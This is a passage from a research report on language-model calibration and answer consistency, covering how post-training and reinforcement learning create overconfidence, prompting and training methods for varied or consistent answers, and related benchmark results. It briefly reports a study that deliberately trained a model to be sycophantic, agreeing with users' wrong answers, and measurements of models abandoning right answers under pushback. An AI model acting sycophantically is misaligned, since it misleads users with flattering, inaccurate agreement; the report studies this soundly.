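−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

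per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result: a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, would lower its loss. If we nudge up the log-probability of the top answer, the average loss changes at a rate equal to the top share minus the accuracy. The loss can therefore only be at its minimum when the two match. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model that has little to gain from such adjustments must be nearly calibrated.

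The rest of the argument is partly conjecture, because it assumes that pretraining has already made every improvement the model could easily learn. There is a related theorem about families of neural networks, but no proof for language models as developers actually train them.

This adjustment may also be hard to learn, because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Saturn" less likely as an answer, it has to change the probability of the first word, which might be "It's" or "The". At each step, it has to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability g that a response continuing with that token will end in the top answer. Given these estimates, the calculation is short. The model multiplies each candidate's probability by 1 − 0.36g and rescales. The factor is 0.64 for a token that commits the response to the top answer (g = 1) and 1 for a token that rules it out (g = 0). Nakkiran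 and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could do this for any such adjustment, but they do not prove that training would find it.

By this argument, a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own answer distribution before it starts to write, even if it does not know the right answer. The questions must also resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common human misconceptions.

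### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues predict from this argument that base models will be calibrated, that post-training with a different objective can break the calibration, and that step-by-step reasoning can break it even in base models. They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took the questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics questions, after reasoning step by step.

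Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak base model can be wrong often and still be calibrated, because its answers vary more.

These are the calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, using a smoothed version of ECE:

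| Parameters | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

(The table leaves out short answers from the instruct versions. Their errors of about 0.95 would require near-total confidence and almost no right answers, which suggests a formatting problem.)

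The base models erred toward too little confidence when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality, as in the example where five of ten answers were Saturn. This is the milder failure for this report's goal. The instruction-tuned models also had too little confidence on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step, but they had too much on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

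The argument fails for reasoning because a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on five Qwen2.5 base models by training a small add-on for each to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. The add-on predicted worst for step-by-step reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Developers could run this test without an answer key to judge where to trust a base model's answer frequencies, but the experiment covered only GSM8K and one model family.

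Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same difference between base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, they compared both versions of six models on MMLU. They measured the probability of each of the four answer letters, which is how often the model would choose that letter if sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 1. They also tested the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

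| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | ECE, instruct with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13. The chat format added about one point of accuracy and almost three of calibration error, so most of the increase in calibration error comes from the training itself. In each model family, calibration worsened less in the larger model.

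It is less clear which kinds of post-training weaken calibration. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with the same log loss as pretraining, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to harm calibration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with DPO on top of that. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

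That fits the theory, but *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every stage of post-training harmed calibration in Olmo2, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The two results may not conflict, because *BaseCal* measured confidence on TriviaQA by the average probability of the tokens in a response, not by how often the model gave an answer. Supervised fine-tuning could also harm calibration if its examples differ from the test questions, since log loss only favours calibration on data like the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues mentioned only reinforcement learning in their original abstract, but in the abstract of their later conference version they attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

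### What a reward for correctness favours

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces log loss with a score. The model samples complete responses, called rollouts, and each scores 1 if its final answer matches the known right answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes rollouts that score 1 more likely.

Take a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives answer A with probability p, then

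expected reward = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

expected log loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

| Probability of giving A | Expected reward (higher is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | infinite |

Suppose a model has 70% credence in answer A and 30% in answer B, and it answers A with probability p. Expected log loss is lowest when p is 0.7, so the model does best by sampling answers in proportion to its credence. Raising p further increases the loss on questions where B is right by more than it reduces the loss on the others. Expected reward for correct answers rises linearly with p, so it is highest when the model always answers A.

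If A were right only 51% of the time, the expected reward would be 0.49 + 0.02p, where p is the probability of answering A, so the best policy would still be to answer A every time. With enough training, a barely favoured answer would become as stable as a nearly certain one, and you could no longer tell which answers to doubt by asking again. But developers stop training long before that point, and many add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so answers become more concentrated without all becoming fixed.

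*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that the reward is highest only when the model puts all its probability on a single right response. The claim is too strong, because spreading the probability over several right responses earns the same reward. A model that always gave a right response would not be overconfident anyway. The paper also makes a more relevant point, that the concentration carries over to similar questions with different answers and produces confident mistakes there.

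Log loss can produce overconfidence too, if training continues until the model has memorised its examples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why some image classifiers are badly calibrated and base language models are not. Developers of classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on new data starts to rise, while developers of language models watch that loss and stop when it starts to rise.

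### Measurements during reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, using GRPO. This common RLVR algorithm compares each rollout with others for the same problem. On AIME 2024 problems, the model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so high and low scores differed much less.

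Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% after training, and ECE improved from 0.311 to 0.248. ECE can fall because accuracy has risen closer to an already high confidence, so Ma and colleagues also report a measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It worsened from 0.312 to 0.362. By the published formula this measure could never exceed ECE, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, meaning the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

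*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before GRPO, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its right responses than to those in its wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap was narrower.

They also varied a term in the objective that rewards or penalises entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities. Penalising entropy made the model more overconfident, and rewarding it reduced the overconfidence. In another run, they kept entropy close to its starting level throughout training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and ended higher than without this control. At least for this model, higher accuracy did not require such a large loss of variety.

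These are all measurements of token probabilities, which can miss changes in the answers. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a run that rewarded agreement with the majority vote. The model's answers collapsed onto the ones it already favoured, but the average entropy per token fell by only 0.015 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), because the choice of answer depends on a few branching steps and most tokens are routine. When the reward used the true answers, probability moved selectively towards right answers, including on problems where the model had initially favoured a wrong one. RLVR can therefore correct some stable errors, which lowering the temperature cannot do.

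Rewards can also favour something other than correctness. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users even when they are wrong. A response earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to 0.5 more for confident language. After 750 training steps, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38). Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on trivia gave an ECE of 0.099.

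Despite the title, calibration did not collapse. Qwen3-8B had already gone through instruction tuning, and in a check before the experiment it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so the training may have been too weak to change much. Sahoo then used 200 questions with known answers to fit a correction to the models' probabilities. On the other 800, it reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060 with the same correction. Stronger training in sycophancy might still damage calibration. The experiment also measured only answers to neutral questions, and sycophancy may do more harm when a user pushes back.

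### Recovering the lost signal

Post-training may hide a model's information about its own reliability without destroying it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activations in base models that tracks confidence. In all three model families tested, adding this pattern to the activations of the instruction-tuned versions changed the confidence they stated. The researchers suggest that these models may still carry the signal but fail to express it in what they write.

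The *BaseCal* method instead has the base model score the instruction-tuned model's response by the average probability it gives to the tokens. Compared with using the instruction-tuned model's own token probabilities, this reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo2-7B. Semantic entropy did much worse, at 0.19 to 0.36. BaseCal helped less on harder questions. For Llama on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. The method also requires access to the base model, which users of commercial chatbots rarely have.

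Ma and colleagues try to prevent the damage during training. They argue that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward makes the two goals conflict. In an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right, making right responses more likely also raises average confidence, while better calibration would require lowering it. But the calibration part of their proof holds accuracy fixed, and higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, as it did in their GRPO run. The proof therefore shows only that raising accuracy conflicts with lowering confidence, not with improving calibration in general.

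Their remedy, DCPO, makes the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a marker, then a number for its confidence. DCPO rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness as usual, and penalizes the confidence by its distance from a target. The target is a weighted average of the share of the group's rollouts that were right and this rollout's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If six of eight rollouts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right rollout and 0.375 for a wrong one. Each reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens it applies to.

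The table gives averages over the five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. RLCR is an earlier method that puts correctness and calibration into one reward.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | stated by the model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | stated by the model | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | stated by the model | 56.5% | 0.139 |
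| DCPO | stated by the model | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy and had the lowest calibration error. It beat RLCR mainly on accuracy, but RLCR lost less accuracy than it first appears, since GRPO also scored only 57.4% when the model had to state a confidence. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that separating the rewards matters than this comparison does. When they removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.914 with DCPO and 0.556 with GRPO. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO had the same average accuracy as GRPO and reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

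DCPO also lets the model learn from stable errors. If all eight rollouts for a training problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, because none scored above the group average. In DCPO the confidence target is then zero, so the model learns to state low confidence on such problems. But correctness is still the only reward for the answer, and nothing discourages the model from repeating a wrong one. A user would have to rely on the stated confidence, because asking again would bring the same answer. Yu and colleagues instead act on the answers directly by adding an agreement term to the reward.

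## What instructions in the prompt can do

The easiest method is to ask for this behavior in the prompt, with a line such as "Answer the same way every time if you are right, and vary your answer if you are not." This needs no training and no access to the model's internals, but the model needs three abilities to follow it. It has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, since it has no answer key. It has to predict what it would answer in other runs, which it has no access to. And when it is unsure, it has to choose an answer at random.

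Suppose a model's information supports credences of 0.6 in Saturn, 0.3 in Jupiter and 0.1 in Uranus, but the model answers Saturn every time. To vary its answers in proportion to its credences, it would have to switch to Jupiter in about three runs out of ten, even though the prompt is the same each time. If its answers already varied that much, it should change nothing, because more randomness would only make it less accurate. Varying its answers correctly therefore requires information about its own answer distribution as well as its credences.

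### Predicting answers in other runs

Early evidence suggested that models were poor judges of their own consistency. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models number sequences with more than one valid continuation, and asked for the next number in one conversation and the rule in another. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under the rule 4x + 3, but with 15 under another rule on the list given to the models. The number and the rule matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers then showed each model its own two answers and asked whether they matched. The older models tended to accept pairs that did not match, while GPT-4 often rejected pairs that did. Because the models could see both answers, this task partly tested arithmetic and did not require them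 to predict anything.

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the ability that the instruction needs. They asked models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question, then compared each summary with 50 sampled responses. A second model guessed missing words in further responses, once using the summary and once using the 50 samples. The score is the distance between the two sets of guesses, so lower is better. Qwen2.5-72B's summaries scored 94, slightly worse than the 91 it got for giving only its most likely answer. When it reasoned step by step before summarising, the score was 96. But when the researchers first showed it 20 sampled responses, its summary scored 84.

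The pattern was similar across 16 models, and four reasoning models did no better. On 36% of the questions, Qwen2.5-72B's step-by-step summary offered several answers even though all its samples gave the same answer. Models can apparently describe their answer distribution only after seeing samples from it, and a user's instruction doesn't provide any.

Fine-tuning may help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of the output it would give. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same behavioural data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed this training to show strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. As a further objection,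 *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that one group found a model's success in predicting itself was no greater than this similarity would explain.

In the broadest test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) measured nine kinds of behaviour in 12 model configurations and asked the models to predict the results. One behaviour was how often a model gives up a right answer after pushback in each MMLU subject. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with what the models did.

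| Source of the prediction | Giving up right answers | Capability (which subjects are hard) | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
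| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. Llama-3.3-70B, given only a description, predicted that it would never give up a right answer in any subject. The frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

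These results cast less doubt on a model's ability to tell when it might be wrong than on its ability to tell how often it would repeat an answer. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to one model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model could therefore use a general sense of difficulty to judge when to doubt its answer, even if it knows little about itself. (The later section on stated confidence covers whether models can quantify that doubt well.) Predicting how often it would repeat an answer is harder, because stability differs a great deal between models of similar accuracy, as the IBM and GPT-4.1 results showed.

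### Choosing at random

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A all 200 times. Swapping the two percentages made it switch to B, so the instruction did affect its answer, but it chose the more probable option every time instead of 70% of the time.

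A higher temperature would not solve this. On some tasks the top token's score exceeded the next one's by more than 14. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Rewording the prompt did not make random choices match the requested distribution. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one random choice per call, including versions with examples, a warning about the bias and step-by-step reasoning. They measured the total variation distance from the requested distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The average distance for each prompt was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked GPT-4o to write out the distribution instead, the distance was only 0.03, though this was an easy task because the prompt had already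 stated the distribution. On 100 opinion-survey questions, where the model had to supply the percentages itself, its description was still much closer to the real results (0.22) than the pooled answers of simulated respondents were (0.46).

Post-training seems to be part of the cause, since a model that has learned to give its best answer every time is poorly prepared to follow an instruction to do otherwise. In the OLMo-2 family, the average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. *BaseCal* found that calibration worsened at the same stages.

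*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) introduced a prompting method of the same name that works much better. The model is instructed to write a random string and then use it to make the choice. For example, a model might write "q7Lm2x", add up the standard character codes to get 523, and keep the last digit, 3. If digits 0 to 5 stand for Saturn, 6 to 8 for Jupiter and 9 for Uranus, it answers Saturn. Another run would produce a different string and possibly a different planet.

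The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because the biases of individual characters tend to cancel out in the sum. Misaki and Akiba prove this for characters drawn independently. If each character, after conversion to a remainder, is within a total variation distance of 0.25 of uniform, each additional character halves their bound on the remaining bias. This probably explains why the method succeeds where Jang and colleagues' step-by-step prompts failed. Those prompts had the model produce a random number directly, and its random numbers are heavily biased.

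Misaki and Akiba measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The table shows this divergence in thousandths for two kinds of request with unequal probabilities.

| Model | Two options, plain request | Two options, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 | 297 | 45 |
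| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 | 138 | 18 |

A model that chose a 70% option every time would score 117, as GPT-4o did, which fits what Jang and colleagues saw. A score of 9.6 corresponds to missing a 70/30 split by about 12 percentage points. The method also works for reasoning models whose temperature users cannot change.

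Small models may not be able to use such tricks. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Across their tests, the best method without training removed only 19% of the error. They then trained the model by rewarding each rollout according to how rare its outcome was among the other rollouts:

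reward = 2 × (requested probability of the outcome − its share among the other rollouts)

If the request is for 30% heads and 41 of 64 rollouts are heads, each heads rollout gets a reward of −0.67 and each tails rollout gets +0.70, so training shifts probability towards tails. After one to three hours of training on one graphics processor or the equivalent, the probability of heads for the lopsided coin fell from 68% to 4%.

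In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the probabilities. A model following the selective instruction would have to take them from its own credences. Verbalized Sampling includes that step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for several responses with a probability for each, after which a program draws one at random. The method is meant to make a model's jokes or stories more varied, and even there the probabilities may matter less than the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or slightly worse. For factual questions, the random draw would also lose information, because a user would learn more from seeing "Saturn 60%, Jupiter 30%, Uranus 10%" than from seeing one planet drawn from that list.

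### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested the full instruction. Bartsch and colleagues came closest in 2023. They compared prompts that asked explicitly for a number and a rule that matched each other, for the most likely answer, or for a random choice among the valid answers. The wording made little difference to how often the answers matched. But they ran the models at temperature zero, which leaves almost no room for a random choice, and they never asked the models to behave differently depending on whether they were right.

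Researchers could easily test this directly. They would ask a model several hundred factual questions, 21 times each, at its normal settings and without the instruction. They would use the first response only to sort the questions into those answered rightly and wrongly, and the other 20 to measure the agreement rate. They would then ask each question 20 more times with the instruction added and compare the rates. The instruction works if agreement falls on the questions first answered wrongly, for example from 0.70 to 0.45, and stays about the same on the others. If agreement falls equally on both, the instruction has done no more than a higher temperature would.

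Two further prompts, "always give the same answer" and "vary your answers", would show whether the model can change its stability at all. Another could ask the model to list its candidate answers with probabilities and use a random string to choose among them. The researchers would also need to report the accuracy of single responses, since varying an answer usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and to examine separately the questions on which the model made stable errors beforehand. The evidence on random choice suggests that the plain instruction would probably change little. The version with the string might well reduce agreement wherever the model has doubts, but it would not remove stable errors in which the model has high confidence.

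### Showing a model its other answers

Another approach is to let the model see what it answered in other runs. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, do this in four steps:

1. A model, GPT-4 in their tests, rewrites the question in several ways, for instance with synonyms or a different sentence structure.
2. The model under test answers each version.
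3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. For each version of the question, it picks the most correct answer from a list of all the distinct short answers, which also has the option "Don't know the correct answer".

They tried this on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each in five versions, and used a classifier to score how far the answers to the five versions of each question entailed each other. The score rose from 48% to 90% for GPT-4, from 42% to 87% for GPT-3.5 and from 22% to 49% for Llama 3 8B.

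Much of this increase comes from the method itself. Every version of a question comes with nearly the same short list, and answers of one or two words match more easily than whole sentences. Raj and colleagues also describe adding the original answer, which they treat as correct, to the list. This makes sense for producing training data, but a user with a real question has no such answer to add.

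Wrong answers very likely become more stable too, because a model that prefers a wrong option will tend to pick it from the list each time. At 90% agreement, many of GPT-4's wrong answers must have matched each other, unless it was wrong on only about a tenth of the questions. Chain of Guidance was designed to make answers agree, and nothing in it makes wrong ones vary.

Raj and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 produced with Chain of Guidance. For Llama 2 7B Chat, they had people label the answers to about 80 held-out questions as right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.1%, compared with 52.3% after fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance. They also report how often two answers to the same question were both right. The other columns of this table can be calculated from that rate and the accuracy.

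| Llama 2 7B Chat | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.6% | 34.6% | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned without Chain of Guidance | 32.5% | 39.6% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned with Chain of Guidance | 34.7% | 36.8% | 28.5% |

The fine-tuned model was no more likely than the original to be right on both versions of a question or wrong on both, but its entailment score rose from 22% to 27%. The share of pairs with both answers right grew by only two points, so some of the increase probably came from more similar wording or from wrong answers that matched more often. With so few questions, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance.

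The paper's larger gains came from updating all of the model's weights instead of training a small add-on. Updating all the weights raised Llama 3 8B's entailment score from 22% to 53%, but the same kind of fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance reached 50%. Fine-tuning also reduced performance on GSM8K's math problems.

### Choosing prompts by consistency

A developer could also try many prompts and keep the one that gives the most consistent answers, rather than asking the model to be consistent. This needs no answer key, so it is appealing in fields such as philosophy, where people disagree about the answers but can agree that two wordings of a question should get the same answer. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who hopes to use consistency to measure and perhaps train philosophical competence, ran a preliminary experiment to test whether prompts that produce more consistent answers also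 produce better judgments.

Oesterheld used a collection of arguments about conceptual questions. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), it has 287 positions and 763 critiques, all with human ratings. The model rates each critique from 0 to 1. In the baseline prompt in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), 1 means that the critique refutes the argument, and 0.5 means that it poses a significant problem. Oesterheld had models produce 398 slightly reworded critiques, approved each by hand, and collected 20 to 40 ratings of every wording. He measured judging error by how often the model ranked pairs of critiques differently from the human rater, weighting some pairs more than others.

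His measure of inconsistency starts from the squared difference between a model's average ratings of two wordings. Averages of a limited number of ratings differ by luck even if the model treats both wordings alike, so he subtracts the amount that luck would contribute on average. He then divides by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset:

inconsistency = [(x̄ − ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y) / n] / variance of all ratings

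where x̄ and ȳ are the average ratings of the two wordings, Var X and Var Y are the variances of the individual ratings, and n is the number of ratings per wording. Suppose the averages are 0.62 and 0.54, each set of 20 ratings has a variance of 0.01, and the variance across the dataset is 0.04. The squared difference is 0.0064, subtracting 0.001 leaves 0.0054, and dividing by 0.04 gives 0.135.

Dividing by the variance stops a model from looking more consistent just by bunching its ratings together. If the ratings all move nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, the squared differences and the variance both shrink by a factor of 100. Without the division, a model that rated every critique 0.5 would look perfectly consistent, and some of the random prompts did push the model towards giving low ratings to everything. Oesterheld notes that a model can still exploit the measure by giving many ratings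 of exactly 0 or 1, which increases the variance.

| Comparison | Number | Pearson correlation | p | Spearman (rank) correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, random prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 | 0.28 | 0.0024 |
| Claude Haiku 3, random prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Different models, same prompt | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.36 | 0.042 |
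| Different models, with one outlier included | 33 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.046 |

A positive correlation means that less consistent judges made more errors. The outlier, a Qwen3 model about ten times as inconsistent as the next, affects the rank correlation much less because ranks don't depend on how extreme a value is. The comparison between models could just reflect general capability. There were also clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, which was among the most consistent.

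The result for GPT-5 Nano matters most for choosing a prompt. A correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in judging error between prompts. Both measures were very noisy, so the true link may be stronger. Temperature was not significantly related to either measure, so it probably does not explain the result. But the link did not clearly appear in Haiku 3, which Anthropic retired before Oesterheld could collect more data. He has announced a fuller paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

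Even a strong correlation would only partly serve this report's goal. The measure compares average ratings, so a model whose individual ratings vary widely still counts as consistent if the averages match. It also doesn't separate critiques that a model rates accurately from those it rates inaccurately, so a prompt could score better by making the model's mistakes more consistent.

A prompt change can also raise a model's agreement with individual people's answers while making its overall distribution of answers less accurate. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, November 2026), three models predicted how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, based on six facts about each person, such as age and party. Agreement was measured between the predictions and the respondents' real answers, not between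 runs. A formal, survey-style prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement score on confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety by 0.046, averaged over three positions for party in the profile. But it also moved the predicted distribution of answers further from the real one, which a developer who looked only at individual agreement would have missed. The same change brought the other two models' distributions closer, and 15 of the 17 clear changes in distribution across the study were improvements.

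Huang and Lee also report stability between runs, which was a poor guide to the simulation's quality. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent on whether vaccines are safe (0.97, where 1 is perfect). But in its most common answers, 34% of the simulated respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with only 4% of the real respondents.

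## Training for agreement without checking the answer

Training changes the model and can make its answers agree much more than prompt instructions can. It doesn't need an answer key if it treats the model's most common answer as correct. Some methods train a model to give consistent answers when a question is reworded, as Chain of Guidance fine-tuning did with answers from a stronger model. Others sample many responses to a single wording and reward the most common answer. Neither approach checks whether the answer it reinforces is right, so reinforcing a wrong answer makes that answer more stable too.

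### Agreement across rewordings

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They used templates to word each question in 4 to 15 ways, depending on the dataset, and calculated the probability the model gave each answer under each wording. If the same answer was the most probable for more than half of the wordings, they used it as the training label for all of them, whether or not it was right.

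The loss has three terms:

loss = λ × average of −log p(winning answer) over all wordings
 + β × divergence among the confident wordings
 + w × average divergence of the other wordings from the confident ones

The first term makes the winning answer more probable under every wording. The other two terms depend on selecting the wordings that favour the winner by the widest margins. The second makes the selected wordings' probability distributions more alike, and the third pulls the distributions of the remaining wordings towards the average of the selected ones. The weights λ and β are fixed, while w grows when the remaining wordings give the winner a much lower probability. If all the wordings already agree confidently, the last term drops out. If no answer has a strict majority, the loss is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

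If at least six of ten wordings produce the same wrong answer, the method trains all ten towards it. Five matching answers have no effect, so the method at least does not reinforce the most scattered errors.

Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets, one at a time. They measured agreement as the chance that two wordings of a question get the same answer. They reported F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model applies a label wrongly or misses a case where it belongs.

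| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 85 | 97 | 85 | 96 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 51 | 77 | 35 | 70 |
| ANLI R1 (whether one text follows from another) | 52 | 79 | 39 | 58 |
| ANLI R3 (the same task, third round) | 53 | 69 | 31 | 36 |
| WiC (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | 85 | 87 | 11 | 10 |
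| Average of all 11 | 67 | 78 | 48 | 56 |

Most of the benefit came from the vote. The first term alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full method. The gains also carried over to other tasks. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by similar amounts.

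Training very likely made some wrong answers more stable too. On ANLI R3, agreement rose by 16 points and F1 by less than 5. If accuracy was close to the F1 of 36, at most 36% of pairs of wordings could have shared the right answer after training, and about a third must have shared a wrong one. On WiC, where the original model's votes were especially unreliable, agreement rose slightly while F1 fell. Across all datasets, 94% of validation questions had a strict majority, but the majority labels had an F1 of only 59.5, so the model must have learned from many wrong labels.

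### Rewarding the most common answer

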